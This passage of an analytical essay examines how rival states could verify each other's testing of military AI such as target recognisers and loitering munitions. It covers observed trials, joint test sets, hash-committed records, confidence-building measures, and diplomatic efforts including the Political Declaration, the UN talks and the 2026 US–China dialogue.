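A gap in testing can be less obvious than a missing season. The earlier plan of 20 trials covered every pair of conditions, but at most 400 of the 1,280 three-way combinations. If the testers published the plan, anyone with a spreadsheet could list the 880 or more untested combinations. An untested combination isn't necessarily a weak one, so the enemy would be taking a chance. But the recogniser's owner wouldn't know whether it was weak either, and the enemy would choose when and where to try it.

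The owner could publish only the overall score of 91%. This would hide the lack of snow in the tests, but it would be poor evidence of rigour, because a lax state could publish the same score after testing on easy pictures. If the owner publishes nothing, the rival learns little, since rigorous states also have gaps to hide. If 80% of rigorous states and 90% of lax ones kept their test conditions secret, a rival that initially saw a 50% chance that the owner was rigorous would lower its estimate only to 47%.

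Secrecy also harms a military's own side. The Pentagon cited operational security when it removed its public test reports, but allies and American researchers used those reports too. A commander who doesn't know that the recogniser was never tested in snow may deploy it there, a mistake that would help an enemy.

The dilemma is smaller for gaps that the owner has already closed. Once engineers have retrained the recogniser on snow and testers have confirmed the improvement, the owner can publish the old failure and the repair together. The owner sacrifices less than in the Bayesian example, because it admits a real fault but no longer has the weakness. The rival would still have to decide whether to believe the claimed repair, perhaps with the help of cooperative checks.

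For current systems, a state can publish its testing procedures and keep the test conditions secret. It could reveal who holds the images reserved for testing, how many trials it runs and who can stop a programme. A rival could check some of this against budgets and staffing, but it would still not know whether the tests covered a particular condition, such as snow.

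## What a rival could verify with the testing state's cooperation

To reassure a rival, a state could go beyond publishing its test procedures and invite the rival's officers to a trial, or let them check some of its records. What the officers could verify depends on what the state claims, because "we test our weapons properly" combines five claims, and any one can be false while the others are true.

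| Claim | What the rival would need to see | Secrets this exposes | How a cheat could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure: the state has rules for testing | The rules, and the staff and ranges for carrying them out | Few | Write strict rules and ignore them |
| Application: testers followed the rules for this weapon | Dated records, or the trials themselves | Which weapons are nearly ready | Write records of trials that never happened |
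| Results: the weapon performed as stated | Raw records, or a repeat of some trials | The weapon's strengths and weaknesses | Leave out the failures |
| Coverage: the trials match the conditions of use | The full list of test conditions, and the plans for using the weapon | Gaps in the tests, and war plans | Describe a narrower use than the planned one |
| Version: troops have the version that testers tried | The software in weapons chosen at random | The software, which an enemy could search for flaws | Install the tested version for the inspection and replace it later |

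The owner of the hypothetical vehicle recogniser could honestly make every claim except the one about coverage. The owner had a procedure, followed it, measured 91% and deployed the model that had been tested. A rival could confirm all of that and still be unable to predict how the recogniser would perform in snow.

A rival may not need all five. If it only fears that the other side is skipping tests to get ahead, evidence that testers followed the procedure may be enough. If it fears an accidental attack on a bus or a patrol boat, it also needs to know the test results, what conditions the tests covered, and whether the model in a fielded weapon matches the tested one. It would verify the match through a technical proof.

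### Watching a trial

An observed trial of the invented loitering munition might go like this:

1. The two states agree on what the observers may see, such as the munition's flight path and the vehicle it attacks, but not the pictures from its camera.
2. The observers pick several munitions at random from a depot, so that the owner can't prepare a special one.
3. On the day, they draw a scenario from an agreed list, for example buses on a road at dusk.
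4. They count the attacks themselves and compare their count with the owner's records.

Invited observers can confirm that trials take place and that the testers record the results. They can't learn much about rare errors in a short visit. If they watch 20 flights past a bus and see no attack, the true rate of attacks could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. They would have to watch 299 flights without an attack to support a rate below 1% at the same confidence level.

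The rival's observers would also learn some secrets, because anyone who watches the munition search can estimate how high it flies and how long it takes to react. The testing state could limit this by showing only how the munition responds to civilian vehicles.

The owner could cheat by programming the munition to behave differently over the test range. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised an official emissions test and cut emissions during it. The owner could also cheat without changing any code, by using different settings for visitors and for war. On the strict setting, which visitors would see, the munition attacks 1 in 1,000 trucks, and on the loose setting, used in war, it attacks 10 in 1,000.

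### Running a jointly agreed test set

Two states could also test the recogniser indoors on pictures supplied by both sides. Each might bring 500 labelled pictures under seal and open them only on the day, so that the owner can't train its model on the rival's pictures. They would settle any disputes over the labels before seeing the model's answers. The owner's technicians would then run the model on an isolated computer while both sides watch, and the computer would report only the total number of errors.

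Even total scores can reveal too much if the states repeat a confidence-building test. Say the model gets 810 of 900 pictures right in one round. In the next round, the rival adds 100 pictures of its newest camouflage net, and the total rises to 820 of 1,000. By subtraction, the rival learns that the model got only 10 of the 100 new pictures right, so the net works well against it.

The states can reduce this danger by running a single round and using mostly civilian vehicles. Pictures of buses and ambulances are not secret, and neither side gains from attacking these vehicles. But a model that never reported a tank would get a perfect score on a set of only civilian vehicles, so the set also needs some military vehicles, preferably old ones like the T-72 that both sides know well.

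This test is better than an observed trial for measuring an error rate, because a computer can process thousands of pictures in a day. But it leaves out the crew, the radio link and the weather. Its results also apply only to the model on the computer, and the owner could bring a more cautious model than the one its troops use.

### Using a trusted third party

A third party, such as a laboratory in a neutral country, could examine the owner's complete records and tell the rival only whether the owner's claims are true. In principle, it could also compare the test conditions with the owner's plans to judge the tests' coverage, without revealing either to the rival.

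In practice, few states would show their war plans to a foreign laboratory. Its staff would need the owner's permission to read secret records and the rival's confidence that they couldn't be bribed or deceived, and few people would have both. The laboratory would also be an obvious target for spies, since it would hold everything the owner wanted to hide in one place. And its staff could judge only the records they received, so an owner could pass by withholding others.

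The third party could more realistically take a smaller job that teaches it little worth stealing, such as storing the sealed pictures for a joint test or choosing at random which munitions the observers inspect.

### Committing to records with a hash

Two rivals can use a cryptographic hash to do part of this checking without a third party. A hash function turns any file into a short code, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different code. With a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code or to find a second file with the same code.

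Imagine that the munition's owner runs 10,000 trials in which it flies past a truck:

1. After each trial, the testers write a record with the date, software version, terrain, weather and result, and add a long random number to it.
2. They calculate the record's hash and give it to the rival the same day. The rival now holds a code it can't read, and the owner has committed itself to the record.
3. When the trials are over, the owner states the overall result.
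4. The two sides draw some of the records at random, by a method that neither can control.
5. The owner hands over those records with their random numbers. The rival recalculates the hashes and compares them with the codes it received earlier.

The random number in each record is essential. The conditions listed earlier can combine in 4,096 ways, and each trial has two possible results, so there are only 8,192 possible descriptions of a trial. Without the random number, a rival who knew the format could hash every possible record for each date and version, and read the whole archive by matching hashes.

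If the testing state has forged 5% of its records and a rival opens 59 at random, there is about a 95% chance that they include at least one forged record. The calculation is the same as for 59 failure-free trials.

A state that wants to hide rare failures may need to forge fewer records than that, so its rival would have to open more of them. On its loose setting, the munition would attack about 100 of the 10,000 trucks. To claim the strict setting's rate, the owner would have to hide about 90 of those attacks by forging their records, which are 0.9% of the total. If the rival opened 59 records, it would have only about a 41% chance of finding a forgery. It would need to open about 330 to raise that chance to 95%.

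A rival can prove that the owner changed a record after handing over its hash, because the codes won't match. If the record was false from the start, the codes will still match, so the rival needs other evidence, such as notes from a trial that its observers attended or a satellite picture that shows an empty range on the date in the record.

The owner could also leave out a bad trial. If it numbers every trial and commits to the schedule before testing starts, a missing record will leave a gap. This is only a partial remedy, because the owner could still explain the gap by saying, for example, that fog had forced it to cancel a flight.

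The check therefore proves that nobody altered the opened records after the commitment, and makes large-scale alteration of the rest unlikely. It does not show whether the tests were realistic, because every hash would match even if the owner had flown all 10,000 trials past trucks parked in clear desert.

Opening records also reveals some of what the owner wanted to keep secret. If none of 59 randomly chosen records is from a trial in snow, the rival can be 95% confident that snow made up less than 5% of the trials. The owner could avoid this by hashing each part of a record separately and opening only the date, version and result. But then the rival couldn't check which conditions the tests covered, and the other methods leave that most in doubt.

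### Why coverage is the hardest claim to verify

The testing state itself doesn't know where it will use the weapon. If a Russian inspector had asked Maven's developers in 2021 whether their tests matched the conditions of the next war in which the system would be used, even an honest answer would probably have been wrong, because they had not prepared it for Ukraine.

Where the owner does have plans, it has good reason to hide them. Records of 400 trials over a full-size copy of the rival's main naval base would be excellent evidence that testing had covered an attack on that base, but they would also lead the rival to expect one. A state could hide its intentions by testing in every climate and against every type of target, but few states could afford to. A state can also lie about its intentions with little risk because, as Lawfare points out, possessing AI reveals little about how a state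 plans to use it.

The rival knows some of the conditions the weapon would meet, because it knows which nets, decoys and jammers it would use, but it won't tell the weapon's owner. Neither state has a complete list of conditions that an inspector could check the tests against.

Coverage is easier to check in peacetime, when forces meet in places that both sides know. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose an agreement on how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles should behave when they encounter another state's forces, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. They point out that outsiders can see how an autonomous system behaves, even though they can't see its programming, and so could tell whether it follows such rules.

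Two navies could draw up a list of likely encounters, such as a warship crossing a drone boat's path at 500 metres in fog. Each navy could test its boats against the list, show the other some of the trials and then watch how the other's boats behave at sea. The list would reveal no war plans, because both navies already know where they patrol. But an agreement doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Horowitz and Scharre note that air and naval incidents between the United States and China continued after they signed agreements on such encounters in 1998 and 2014. A boat that behaves well on patrol could also run different software in a war.

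### Exchanging test practices

Confidence-building measures are steps that states take, alone or together, to build trust and avoid unintended war. They became prominent in the Cold War and usually involve sharing information or giving advance notice. Most proposals on the testing of military AI are of this kind and require much less access than an inspection.

Horowitz and Scharre worry that states will cut testing short because they think their rivals are doing so, and that the result will be a "race to the bottom" on safety. They propose four measures against this:

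- Leaders publicly stress the importance of testing, ideally while they invest in it.
- States publish how they test military AI, without technical details of particular systems.
- States agree on international standards for such tests.
- Civilian researchers from different countries work together on AI safety.

The proposal to publish test processes follows an existing American practice. The United States encourages other countries to conduct strict legal reviews of new weapons, but doesn't share its own reviews of specific weapons. In terms of the five claims, a state that did the same for testing would let its rivals check the procedure and little else. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that common standards would be "not enforceable or verifiable". They still expect the standards to be useful, because like-minded states could rally around them.

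Horowitz and Scharre also raise the main objection to their own proposals, which is that a rival that learns to test better can field better weapons. Suppose a rival's munition attacks 40 of every 100 tanks and mistakenly attacks 10 of every 1,000 trucks. Its engineers use better testing to find and fix faults, and it now attacks 80 tanks and 1 truck. The rival's neighbour is safer from accidents in peacetime, but would lose twice as many tanks in a war. Horowitz and Scharre don't decide which danger is greater, and suggest that states share only general information about how they organise their tests.

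The objection seems weak for general methods, because the Pentagon has already published its manual and guidebooks. A Chinese engineer can read about independent test datasets without a diplomatic exchange. An exchange might still help, since some of the Chinese writers in Bresnick's study complained that they lacked standards for testing AI. The objection is much stronger for practical skills, such as how to make synthetic snow that resembles real snow. A military could sensibly share methods for finding unintended attacks and withhold methods for finding hidden tanks, although some methods do both.

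Later work has taken up the idea but hasn't settled what states should exchange. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research, UNIDIR (2023), started a project on confidence-building measures for military AI with a survey of the risks. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) draws on a workshop and surveys with state representatives, and reports areas of agreement and shared concerns. In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, Romansky (2025) sees such measures as a way forward while global talks are deadlocked. She attributes the deadlock partly to a belief that states have to trade off security against law and ethics.

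*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that psychology and the behaviour of organisations will influence nuclear risk more than the technology will. If that is right, states should also exchange information on how they train and test operators, because a rival that checked only a model's error rate would not learn whether the crew trusts the model too much.

Specialists from rival countries can agree on a good deal. In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a list of 22 practices after nearly two years of unofficial talks, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). Their recommendations include:

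- testing under conditions as close as possible to those of use
- a rigorous process for finding and correcting hazards before a system moves to a new setting
- identifying possible catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command and control
- publishing parts of each state's approach to testing
- sharing lessons between governments, including on incidents

The experts also suggest that governments consider which practices could go into a binding agreement and what enforcement, if any, would be appropriate. This leaves open whether one state should ever check another's tests. The list is good evidence that Chinese and American specialists share ideas about testing, but the experts did not represent their governments, so it commits neither country to anything.

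### The Political Declaration and the summits

Governments have accepted less than the experts propose, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to let the other check its weapons tests.

The most specific commitment on testing is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. The United States developed it, and it was first presented at a summit in The Hague in February 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), but China and Russia had not.

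The November 2023 text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (AGORA, 2023) has much in common with the Pentagon's own principles. It calls on states to subject the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance within their well-defined uses" throughout a system's life, and to make sure that systems that keep learning don't lose critical safety features.

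The only audits the declaration mentions are by a state's own "relevant defense personnel". Endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate. A rival could use such a release to check that a procedure exists, but it would have no right to see test records, even if it had also endorsed the declaration.

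At a later summit on military AI, the United States and China declined to join the final declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, called on all countries to be prudent and to give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage", but a rival can't test a weapon against principles this general.

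### The UN talks

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. They had not decided whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

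The conference ended on 21 November and gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee vote in October. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch blames years of stalemate on states that misuse the consensus rule, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

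This forum is therefore unlikely to arrange inspections of weapons tests any time soon. States have not yet decided what the rules will be or how to check compliance. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference couldn't review how states are carrying out the existing convention because they disagreed over procedure. A UN inspectorate would also face opposition from the United States, which in October 2025 called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive" (United States, 2025).

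### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. Neither quoted passage mentions weapons or testing, and the two are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

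The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November, before travelling to China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is close to what Horowitz and Scharre proposed, but it seems to concern the general-purpose models that companies release. The exchange could affect military use indirectly, since the Pentagon puts such models on its networks, but it might not cover a recogniser in a munition.

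Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the more general Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for better communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

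A rival would struggle to verify either version. It can see that a drone struck a ship, but not whether an officer approved the target. "Involved" is also vague. A commander who marks a square on a map and launches the munition in hunt mode is involved in the decision, even though the munition then picks which tank to strike.

The incident channel is meant for warnings after something has gone wrong. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. He expects that whether the channel survives tense times will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can manage now.

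A channel of this kind could still make committed test records useful without a new inspection agreement. If an American drone boat rammed a Chinese patrol vessel in fog, Washington might say that the collision was an accident and that the boat had passed 300 trials in fog. If Washington had given Beijing the hashes of those trial records a year earlier, it could now release the records for Beijing to check against the hashes. Beijing could then rule out that the records had been written after the collision, which it couldn't do without the hashes, though it could still doubt that the trials were realistic.
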